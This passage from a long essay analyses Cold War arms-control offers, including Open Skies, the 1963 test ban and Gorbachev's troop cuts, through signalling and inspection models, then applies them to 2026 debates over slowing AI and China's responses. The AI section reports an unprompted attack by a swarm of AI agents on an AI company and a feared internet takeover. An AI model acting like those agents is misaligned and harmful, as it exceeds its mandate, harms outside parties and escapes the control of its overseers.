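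In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted the events of 1963 as a test of such a policy. One sign of success was that the Soviet Union decided, five days after the speech, to stop producing strategic bombers. Another was its promise not to test in the atmosphere during the treaty negotiations. The two countries also agreed within ten days on a direct line between their capitals, although Kennedy had said in his speech that this was already proposed. Bunn adds reductions in military budgets, troops in central Europe, and the production of fissile material.

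By the autumn the experiment was stalling. Etzioni thought that Western hopes had risen higher than the administration wanted, that allies such as West Germany were objecting, and that Kennedy did not want more concessions before an election year. He also noticed that Moscow had started making its own offers. Washington now had to respond or lose the goodwill, and it risked losing control of the process.

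It isn't clear that Kennedy was running an experiment. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled that he himself had not heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy planned no initiatives beyond the speech, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly. The testing pause of 1958 to 1961 is a less encouraging example, because it began with a unilateral Soviet step that the West matched but collapsed in less than three years. The treaty of 1963 lasted longer partly because it turned an informal pause into an obligation.

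Osgood's method can help in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a deadlock, because a side that prefers the arms race can accept every concession and do nothing in return. Osgood gave no exact rule for when the other side should then stop making concessions.

### Gorbachev's cuts

A quarter of a century later, Gorbachev took a much larger step. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years. It would do so unilaterally, whatever happened in the East-West talks in Vienna, according to the official English text printed in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988).

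The Soviet Union still led in conventional forces in Europe. In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, Gorbachev promised reductions that included some of the units that worried NATO most. He said he would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and would also withdraw troops trained for assault landings and river crossings.

| | Announced cut | Size before the cut | Share |
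|---|---|---|---|
| All Soviet forces | 500,000 men | About 5.1 million | 10 percent |
| Soviet troops in the three countries | 50,000 men | About 500,000 | 10 percent |
| Soviet tank divisions in eastern Europe | 6 | 14 | 43 percent |

The totals for eastern Europe come from a 1989 Los Angeles Times analysis, *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, which relied on a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

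Gorbachev also promised to remove 10,000 tanks and 8,500 artillery pieces. Historians at the National Security Archive say all 10,000 tanks were to come from eastern Europe, but analysts at the time said only 5,000 were. The rest would presumably have come from the European part of the Soviet Union, where he had promised similar reductions.

Unlike Kennedy, Gorbachev was giving up something his country already had. A government can send troops back across a border in a few weeks, but it would need much longer to rebuild a disbanded division. The cuts were also politically risky at home. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev warned him about opposition in the armed forces and urged him to prepare housing for the officers he would retire early. Gorbachev never fully followed the advice, and the officers' anger contributed to the attempted coup of August 1991.

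The West did not have to reveal or sign anything. If Gorbachev didn't deliver, Western governments would be no worse off, provided they had not cut their own forces in the meantime.

Gorbachev cared a great deal about publicity, but he also intended to withdraw the troops. In June 1988 the scholar Georgy Arbatov had advised him that unilateral cuts, for instance in tanks, would impress European opinion and speed up talks with the next American president. At a Politburo meeting after the speech, Gorbachev objected to publishing the true size of the military budget because it would spoil the speech's propaganda effect.

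### How the West responded

The announcement surprised American intelligence. Two weeks before the speech, the CIA and other agencies had predicted that Moscow would prefer to negotiate mutual reductions and might disguise a reorganisation of its army as a unilateral cut. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst, was testifying to senators while Gorbachev spoke. He said that if, a week earlier, his analysts had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy".

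Reagan and President-elect George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev in New York that day. Reagan said that from a brief report it "all sounded good to him", and Bush asked for time to review the issues. In Rome, the Italian defence minister complained to Paul Nitze that parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat", which made it hard to maintain defence spending.

The next day the *New York Times* compared Gorbachev's vision to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points. Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander and Eisenhower aide, called the troop cuts the most significant step since NATO's founding. Other commentators were more careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* (1988) said he would change Europe's political and military landscape "if he can deliver", but noted that he would still have more than twice as many men under arms as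 the United States.

On 13 December, Bertram (1988) argued in *Gorbachev demonstrated weakness strength* that Soviet economic weakness forced Gorbachev to cut military spending quickly. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted that the pool of recruits was shrinking and asked whether the 500,000 men to be dismissed would be combat troops or construction brigades. The question was fair, though Gorbachev's promise to disband six tank divisions had already answered part of it.

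Economic strain made the promise easier to believe in the short run, because a government that needs to save money has a reason to carry out its cuts. It was much weaker evidence of what Moscow would do once the economy recovered. American intelligence analysts disagreed about this in an estimate from early in Bush's presidency. Some thought Gorbachev wanted breathing space and saw a serious risk that Moscow would return to its old behaviour. Others believed he was changing how the Soviet Union defined its interests.

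Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, was sceptical and opposed an early summit in 1989 because he thought it would help "the current Soviet propaganda campaign". This account comes from his 1998 memoir, so it is weaker evidence than a document from the time, but it fits the caution Bush showed in New York. Scowcroft worried mainly that good feelings would lead Western governments to relax. The worry was reasonable, because a unilateral cut is safe for the other side only if that side does not lower its guard too far in response, but it was no reason to avoid negotiating.

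Bush did not meet Gorbachev again until the Malta summit of December 1989. The Berlin Wall had fallen the month before, and communist governments in eastern Europe were collapsing without Soviet troops stepping in to save them. These events probably did more than the speech to change minds in Washington. The sceptics had feared that Moscow would return to its old policy after a rest, and the loss of its allies would be far harder to reverse than a cut in troops.

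The National Security Archive historians argue that the United States, out of suspicion, wasted at least a year in which the two countries could have made large nuclear reductions. Soviet documents show that Gorbachev was ready to move quickly, but Bush's advisers had no access to them at the time. The two governments signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991. That autumn Bush ordered a withdrawal of American tactical nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev immediately reciprocated, much as Osgood had hoped rivals would.

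## Why the offers were refused: what the cases and the experiments show

Moscow refused some American offers between 1946 and 1992 and accepted others, so comparing them is a rough test of the four explanations: unfavourable terms, doubts about American intentions, bias against the source, and Soviet politics. The table includes nine American offers and one Soviet offer, Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988, when the Soviet Union led in conventional forces. "Relative position" means how the two sides' strengths compare.

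| Offer | Effect on relative position if kept | Exposure of the trailing power | Who paid first | Public or private | What else the leading power was doing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly lasts until the final stage | High | Soviet Union | Public | Testing bombs at Bikini | Refused |
| Atoms for Peace speech, 1953 | American lead grows unless its share is about ten times larger | Low | Both together | Public, with private talks | Announcing massive retaliation, testing Bravo | Refused at first |
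| Atomic agency as revised, 1954–56 | Almost none | Low | Both together, in small amounts | Mostly private | Setting up the agency without Moscow | Accepted |
| Open Skies, 1955 | No limits, but Soviet forces become easier to attack | Very high | Both together | Public, as a surprise | Developing the U-2 | Refused |
| Open Skies test strip, 1956 | Almost none | Low | Both together | Private | Had just stopped sending camera balloons | Refused |
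| Test suspension and treaty, 1963 | Little, with room to catch up underground | None | United States, by a small amount | Public, after private letters | Preparing for tests in 1964 | Accepted |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | American lead stays | High, with the number of inspections left open | Both together | Public | Planning a NATO nuclear fleet | Refused |
| Shared missile defence, 1985–86 | Roughly equal if kept, much worse if broken | Some | Mostly the Soviet Union | Both | Restricting sales of technology | Refused |
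| Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988 | Soviet lead shrinks | None | Soviet Union | Public | Hiding its military budget | Welcomed, but slowly believed |
| Open Skies treaty, 1992 | Almost none | Low, because satellites had already seen the airfields | Both together | Public, then negotiated | Withdrawing tactical nuclear weapons | Accepted |

### The pattern in the cases

The terms of the offers predict the results better than anything else in the table, though ten cases are too few for statistics and most of them differ in several columns at once. Moscow refused the Baruch Plan, Open Skies and the missile freeze, each of which would have kept the Soviet Union behind or shown the Americans its weak points even if Washington had honoured every promise. The three American offers that Moscow accepted did very little to keep it behind or reveal its weak points.

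Bad terms were usually enough to make a rival refuse, but Moscow also refused two offers with good terms. Inspecting the 1956 test strip would have revealed almost nothing, but Moscow may have refused because it feared what would come next. Reagan's shared missile defence would have helped the Soviet Union if he and his successors had kept the promise, but Gorbachev refused it partly because he didn't believe Reagan.

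It is harder to tell whether Moscow cared more about its relative position or about exposure to inspection. Open Skies limited no weapons, so exposure must explain most of that refusal. Moscow's refusal of the 1964 freeze would be the best evidence for relative position, but the freeze also required inspectors, so it raised both concerns. Moscow at first refused Atoms for Peace even though it came without inspectors, but it never complained about the ratio of the contributions.

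American negotiators gave Moscow good reason to be suspicious of their proposals. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the arms talks, describes a competitive American approach that sought limits on Soviet advantages, such as numbers, while leaving the United States free to develop its strengths in high technology, including counterforce weapons, which are designed to destroy the other side's weapons. According to the book, Reagan and George H. W. Bush continued this approach while describing their aim as strategic stability. Soviet officials who asked which side a proposal would favour were asking much the same question as the Americans who had written it. Soviet proposals favoured the Soviet Union just as reliably, so seeking an advantage didn't make every American proposal a trick.

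The cases are mixed evidence that doubts about intentions were the main obstacle. If they were, sacrifices by the leading power should have helped, and the offers of 1963 and 1988, when the leader made a sacrifice first, went fairly well. But Kennedy gave up only tests that he couldn't have carried out for about a year, and Moscow accepted the atomic agency without any prior American sacrifice. Publicity doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures either, because Kennedy and Gorbachev made their offers in speeches, as Baruch and Eisenhower had.

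Soviet politics explains less than one might expect. Khrushchev rejected Open Skies in 1955 but accepted a test ban in 1963, and the Soviet position on the missile freeze stayed the same after he fell. Jane Vaynman, a political scientist, argues in a book on arms control between adversaries that uncertainty after a change of leader or unrest can make agreement possible. Governments that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while governments that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive inspection. Stalin's death created such uncertainty, and the atomic agency followed within a few years. But Moscow refused Open Skies in the same period, so the uncertainty can at most have made agreement possible when the terms were better.

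### What a rival can learn from an offer

An offer is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere leader is more likely to make it than an insincere one. Suppose a Soviet leader thinks there is a 20% chance that an American president is sincere and would carry out an offer. If any president would make the offer, sincere or not, because it is easy to make and looks good in the newspapers, then the Soviet leader should still put the chance at 20% after hearing it.

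Now suppose that all 20 sincere presidents would make the offer but only a quarter of the insincere ones would, because the offer is expensive. Then 20 sincere presidents and 20 insincere ones would make it, so when the Soviet leader hears the offer, the probability that it comes from a sincere president rises to 0.5.

In general, let *p* be the rival's belief before the offer, *s* the chance that a sincere leader would make it, and *f* the chance that an insincere leader would. Bayes' rule gives the belief afterwards as

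*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 0.2 and *s* at 1, the results are:

| Chance that an insincere leader makes the offer | Belief after the offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 1/10 | 0.71 |
| 1/36 | 0.90 |

An offer can also reduce trust. A rival might think there is a 20% chance that a president is sincere. If an insincere president would always make his offer as a public surprise, while a sincere one would do so only half the time because he would often prefer to talk in private, then a surprise offer should lower the rival's estimate to about 11%. Eisenhower kept Open Skies from his closest allies so that he could announce it dramatically, and his planners expected to gain whether Moscow accepted or refused. Khrushchev had little reason to trust him more because of the speech, and perhaps some reason to trust him less.

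The last row of the table matters because betrayal can do great harm. In the earlier example, refusing was worth 0, a kept agreement 10 and a broken one −90, so the recipient had to be more than 90 percent sure that the maker was sincere. A recipient who starts out 20 percent sure reaches that level only if fewer than one insincere leader in 36 would make the same offer, and few diplomatic gestures are that convincing. But if better terms reduce the loss from betrayal to 10, the recipient needs to be only more than 50 percent sure, which requires that fewer than one insincere leader in four would make the offer. The safer terms therefore help as much as making the gesture nine times more convincing.

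This is probably why such a weak signal was enough for the test ban of 1963.

### Where the cost comes from

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how governments can use costly signals to reassure each other. In his model, reassurance works when trustworthy governments will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sincere government values a lasting agreement at 30, while an insincere one gains only 10, from good publicity and a rival that relaxes. If an opening concession means a loss of 5, both will make it, so it isn't evidence of sincerity. If the loss is 20, only the sincere government will make the concession. If the loss is 40, neither will.

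The sincere government also has to worry that its rival won't respond. With an even chance of a response, the agreement is worth only 15 to it in advance, so it will no longer give up 20. It can still distinguish itself from a fraud by giving up between 10 and 15. If it thinks the chance of a response is less than one in three, it won't give up even 10, and nothing it is willing to do will distinguish it. Two governments that would both have kept an agreement can therefore fail to reach one because each expects the other to refuse.

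In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for its predictions about the direction in which signals change behaviour. This makes it more likely that the basic mechanism is real, though the participants did not risk invasion if they guessed wrong.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can make a signal costly: sinking costs and tying hands. A leader sinks costs by spending resources in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, usually through punishment by voters or others at home.

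Gorbachev gave up military strength upfront when he began to disband tank divisions. Kennedy's announcement that the United States wouldn't be the first to resume atmospheric tests constrained him a little, since breaking a public promise would have embarrassed him.

Tying hands works less well for a concession to an unpopular rival, because the people who are supposed to punish the leader for breaking the promise may prefer that he break it. Senator Knowland would hardly have punished Eisenhower for dropping Open Skies. Reagan had the same problem with his offer to share missile defenses with the Soviet Union, since keeping that promise would probably have caused him more trouble at home than breaking it.

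In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two other kinds of cost: installment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can later lower by following through. For example, a country could hand over a valuable deposit that it gets back only by keeping the agreement, so only a sincere country would expect to recover it. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when the costs were low.

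None of Eisenhower's offers included anything like a deposit. In December 1953 he could have sent some uranium to a neutral country and invited Moscow to contribute a tenth as much. The United States could easily have spared it, given how quickly its stockpile was growing, and Soviet officials would have had more than his speech to judge. This wouldn't have answered Moscow's main stated objection, which was that the pool wouldn't reduce anyone's stock of bombs.

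Larson, who blames distrust for missed chances in the Cold War, suggests two remedies in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*: a series of limited agreements that let each side test the other at little risk, or unilateral concessions. Both are sensible if leaders have misjudged each other's motives, but they help much less when the two sides want incompatible things. That was probably the case in 1964, when the United States wanted to keep its lead in missiles and the Soviet Union wanted to end it.

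### Inspection that reveals too much

Even a rival that is certain the leader means what he says now may still refuse, because the agreement needs inspectors, and they will learn things that the leader could later use against the rival.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem with two countries, one that might secretly build weapons and another that wants to be sure the first doesn't. For an agreement to work, inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

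Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. Say that a country gains 40 by cheating successfully and loses 60 if inspectors catch it. Cheating doesn't pay when

60*t* ≥ 40(1 − *t*),

so *t* has to be at least 0.4. The inspecting country gains 50 by keeping the agreement. It could instead use what it has learned to attack or to win an arms race, which would be worth 20 + 60*t*, because better inspection also gives it better intelligence. It keeps the agreement as long as this is no more than 50, so *t* can be at most 0.5. An agreement is possible if the inspectors have between a 40 and a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat.

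If the other country keeps its most important secrets near the weapons that inspectors need to see, exploiting the inspections might be worth 20 + 100*t*. Then *t* can be at most 0.3, so inspection good enough to catch cheating is too dangerous to allow, and no compromise on the number of visits will help.

Coe and Vaynman's model is more complicated because the countries bargain repeatedly and a secret weapons programme may fail, but their numbers would have to pass the same two tests. Surprisingly, they also find that if inspectors could check compliance without learning anything else of military value, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would catch any violation at once, so neither side would need to trust the other.

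Khrushchev's problem in 1955 was even worse than the one in the model, because Open Skies would have exposed Soviet airfields without limiting any American weapons in return.

American officials knew that inspections could expose their own secrets. A 1951 CIA report, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, said that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". A top secret American paper on arms control from 1963 said that the Soviet Union's main worry about inspection was military, because access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets to the Americans.

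### Inspectors in Britain, Iraq and a Soviet missile factory

The same fear stopped agreements between other countries. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of air and ground forces. The Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as nobody else found out. The navy minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials were partly worried that if France, a friendly country, saw how little Britain had, it might stop believing the British promise to defend it against Germany.

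Yet the naval treaties of the same period limited battleships without any inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could easily find out about it. Coe and Vaynman argue from this contrast that the decisive difference was how much inspectors would need to see.

Iraq is a harsher example. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The United States was then trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived, which were big enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him personally. Senior American officials took his resistance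 as a sign that he still had something to hide.

Their suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years and planned to resume its work once sanctions ended. But refusing inspection is weak evidence of hidden strength if a weak government would refuse too. Western negotiators seem to have misread Khrushchev's refusal of Open Skies in the same way, if his son's account is right.

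The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how better inspection can save an agreement. It abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, which sat on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the demand worked like a condition designed to be refused, whatever American officials had intended. They eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either.

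When the talks resumed, the Americans asked for access to only one Soviet missile factory. They also designed a sensor for its gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide incompetence. Exposing it would be embarrassing but would not greatly help an American attacker.

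Coe and Vaynman treat this as a change in how dangerous the two governments thought inspection was. By then Gorbachev had also come to think better of Reagan, and the two changes are hard to separate. The sensor reduced the need for trust, but Gorbachev still had to let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory.

An international body could, in principle, do the inspecting and report only whether a country had complied. Under Open Skies, aerial photographs of the Soviet Union would have gone to a neutral office, which would have kept them and told Washington only whether an attack seemed likely. Moscow would have had to believe that the office was impartial and that the CIA couldn't infiltrate it. In the 1990s, US intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi military, which suggests that such a body is hard to protect.

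### Was the price wrong?

Coe and Vaynman don't think a desire for nuclear superiority can by itself explain the lack of agreements. Even a country that wants superiority should want it at the lowest cost. If both sides expect an arms race to end with one of them ahead, they could agree on that result now and save the money they would have spent on the race.

This is a serious objection to the idea that Moscow refused offers because they preserved the American lead, but it depends on what both sides expect the race to produce. If the Soviet Union expected to catch up by the 1970s, a freeze at five to one in 1964 was a much worse result than it could get by building missiles. To be acceptable to Moscow, an agreement that saved both sides money would have had to let it build up to some higher level or compensate it for staying behind. Washington offered neither. The freeze may have failed because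 its terms were too unfavorable to Moscow, a problem that better inspection technology wouldn't have solved.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the 1972 missile agreement succeeded where the freeze had failed because satellites could count launchers without inspectors. But by 1972 the Soviet Union was no longer behind in launchers, so these two cases can't show that better monitoring would have been enough while it was still behind.

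### The same proposal with a different name on it

Unlike historians, psychologists can offer people identical terms from different sources. In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), the psychologist Lee Ross discussed research on how people value an adversary's proposals. One of the first studies, which he ran with Constance Stillinger and others, took place on an American street during the Cold War.

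The researchers asked passers-by about Gorbachev's plan to halve long-range nuclear weapons immediately and get rid of the rest over about fifteen years. They told some people that the plan came from Reagan, some that it came from Gorbachev, and some that it came from unnamed strategic analysts. They counted only people who said they hadn't heard of it.

| Supposed source | Share who thought the plan even-handed or good for the United States |
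|---|---|
| Reagan | 90 percent |
| Unnamed analysts | 80 percent |
| Gorbachev | 44 percent |

Attributing the plan to Reagan instead of to analysts raised its score by 10 percentage points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered it by 36. People apparently reacted far more strongly to the plan coming from an adversary than to it coming from their own president.

Some of that may have been sensible, since a pedestrian with no idea how many missiles each side has can reasonably suspect that a Soviet leader wouldn't propose something bad for the Soviet Union. The mistake is to infer "bad for us" from "good for them", since an arms agreement can be good for both. The survey shows that the source matters a lot, but we can't tell from it how much of the effect is bias.

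*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies of people who lived amid the conflict they were judging. In the first, Israeli Jews evaluated a real peace plan that the Israeli side had written. They liked it less when they thought it was Palestinian than when they thought it came from their own government. These participants presumably knew much more about the dispute than a Californian knew about missiles, so ignorance is a weaker explanation for their reaction.

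In the second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. The researchers also asked about a proposal they attributed to the Israeli government, which was dovish at the time. Arabs and Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. The hawks were judging their own government, so the devaluation followed political disagreement as well as nationality. The reception of a foreign offer might therefore depend on which officials consider it.

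The third study looked at how people interpret the terms of an offer. Two readers can agree on the wording of a plan and still understand "withdrawal" or "security" differently. If interpretation is part of the problem, it should affect vague offers most. Atoms for Peace gave no quantities and Open Skies gave no number of flights, so a suspicious Soviet reader could fill the gaps with whatever worried him.

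An adversary's answer can also change what people think of their own side's offer. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a compromise Israel had proposed. Their ratings of the compromise differed depending on whether the report said the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. Something similar may have happened when Washington shelved its own proposed troop ceiling of 1.5 million men after Moscow accepted it, though the Americans also had practical reasons to worry about their bases abroad.

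### From passers-by to governments

These experiments are good evidence that people react to the source of a proposal, but much weaker evidence about why a government turned one down. A passer-by answers in a minute and forgets about it. The Soviet foreign ministry would have to face the consequences of its answer. It also had months, specialists and its own figures for how many bombs it had, so it didn't have to guess what a proposal would do from who made it.

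On the other hand, expertise may not remove the bias. Officials who spend their careers looking for a rival's tricks may become very good at spotting real ones but also see tricks that aren't there. They may also fear looking naive in front of colleagues more than they fear missing an agreement.

Three cases from diplomatic history serve as rough substitutes for the experiment, and all of them count against the theory that Soviet leaders refused offers mainly because of who made them. Stalin borrowed American wording on arms control in 1946, Moscow accepted the Western troop figures in 1955, and America's own allies shared some of the Soviet objections to Open Skies.

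Khrushchev's behaviour in 1963 is more ambiguous. When he finally accepted the American idea of a partial test ban, he presented it as an old Soviet proposal, perhaps because he thought his own officials and allies would like it better that way. If so, the idea's American origin affected how he presented the ban but didn't stop him from accepting its terms.

Bias probably made Soviet refusals quicker and ruder than they had to be. It could also have tipped a close decision, such as the one about the test strip. But even without bias, Moscow had sufficient reasons to refuse Open Skies and the missile freeze.

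### Dulles and the Soviet concessions

The leading power can dismiss offers too. In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), the political scientist Ole Holsti studied the public statements John Foster Dulles made about the Soviet Union as secretary of state. He sorted several thousand of them by whether they described Soviet policy as hostile or friendly, the Soviet Union as strong or weak, its policies as succeeding or failing, and the country in general as good or bad.

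When Dulles thought Soviet policy was becoming less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and more frustrated. His general opinion of it hardly improved. For example, when Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and suspected that the men would go to work on more dangerous weapons.

A single judgement of this kind can be reasonable. If a hostile government that was short of workers would have made the same cut, then the cut is weak evidence of its intentions, just as an offer that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of a president's sincerity. Soviet economic weakness was real, and it also helped produce Gorbachev's cuts. But Dulles's view left the Soviet Union with almost no way to change his mind, because he could treat hostile acts as proof of hostility and friendly ones as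 proof that American pressure was working.

Holsti relied on public statements, and Dulles had reasons to sound tough in public. In private he could be more flexible, as when he looked for a smaller inspection force that Moscow might accept.

This habit of mind also gives the trailing power a reason to refuse. If the leader takes every concession as a sign that pressure is working, it is likely to apply more, and a Soviet official who understood this would have been wary of conceding first.

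## American proposals to slow AI and China's answers, 2024 to 2026

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries in return for their support, an offer Amodei loosely compared to Atoms for Peace. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually decide they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

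Eisenhower asked Moscow for a little uranium and never suggested that the Soviet Union leave the arms race. Amodei's bargain asks much more, because a country that took it would have to accept a rival's military superiority. A country could therefore believe everything he promised about medicine and economic growth and still refuse. Amodei's plan is more like the American decision of 1954 to go ahead with the atomic agency without Moscow, which made staying outside less attractive. But joining that agency had almost no effect on Soviet weapons.

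Amodei called his plan an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *The AGI entente delusion* that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". The Current Affairs article *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and can set off an arms race.

Amodei wanted a lead because, he told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, if the two countries were evenly matched, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing ahead with a technology of such economic and military value. But according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, because both countries would then get transformative AI at about the same time and keep the existing balance of power.

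Cold War history partly supports both sides. Moscow accepted the test ban of 1963 while it was far behind, but accepted a freeze on missile launchers only after it had caught up. On limits to the main weapons themselves, the record supports LawAI's position.

### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that American companies should slow down. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but that an extra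 year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

- Each company that builds frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
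- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that was possible and with attention to verification.

The steps did not have to come strictly in that order, and companies could go on training models throughout.

Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Washington already limited such sales through export controls, which he wanted to keep and tighten. According to Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, the essay also asked for better security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its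 own model on a better model's answers.

Amodei's argument links the controls to the slowdown. In a passage Shultz quotes, Amodei wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. He thought that if the companies slowed by more than that, projects linked to the party would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily.

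The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If that still holds, the lead is too short to cover the year or two that Amodei wants. He would have to widen it or persuade China to slow down too. Export controls might widen the lead, but they make China harder to persuade.

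Anthropic has said it wants the United States and its allies to widen their lead over China. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, it wrote that if they acted against chip smuggling and distillation, they might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company thought this lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. In 1955, Stassen made a similar case for negotiating from strength.

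A hypothetical example shows how much the controls change the offer. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, measured in months of progress at normal speed, and American companies then work at half speed for two years.

| American speed | Chinese speed | American lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 12 months |
| Half | Full | None |
| Half | Half | 12 months |
| Half | A quarter | 18 months |

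If China continues at full speed, the American slowdown uses up the whole lead, a large concession unlike anything Eisenhower offered. If controls slow China as much as the companies slow themselves, the result is the same as a freeze. If controls slow China more, the lead grows even though the leader really is holding back. Nobody knows how much the controls slow China, but an official in Beijing who had read about the 12 to 24 months would have reason to expect something like the last of these outcomes.

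### Backing from rivals, and a refusal from Trump

Other heads of AI companies supported Amodei within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into his company. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

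On 14 September, President Donald Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to eclipse the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Alberto quotes him as saying of the competition that "whoever wins AI wins".

No government therefore backed Amodei's third step, so Beijing had no official offer to accept, even if it had liked the idea. However sincere he was, Amodei could carry out only the part about his own company.

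American critics also doubted that part. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

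This objection is stronger against the evaluators than against Amodei's sincerity. A company can want both a stock market listing and a slower industry, especially if its rivals slow down too. But these mixed motives make the essay weak evidence to a foreign reader, because a company that cared only about profit would also want Washington to hold back Chinese competitors.

Anthropic has given up some business over China. In an earlier statement on American leadership, Amodei said it was the only frontier company to restrict sales of its AI services to companies under Chinese control. Turning away customers is a costly signal to Beijing that Anthropic is serious about denying China the technology, since a company that didn't care would have kept selling. That signal doesn't help anyone trying to persuade Beijing to cooperate.

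### What Chinese officials and newspapers objected to

The Foreign Ministry's answer was fairly restrained. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance." KPBS reported that the ministry wanted all parties to work together on AI.

The state-run newspaper Global Times had been harsher in an editorial the day before. It said the essay looked like a plan for global AI security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", and called it a "Cold War playbook". Alberto attributes this phrase to Xi Jinping, China's leader, but it came from the newspaper.

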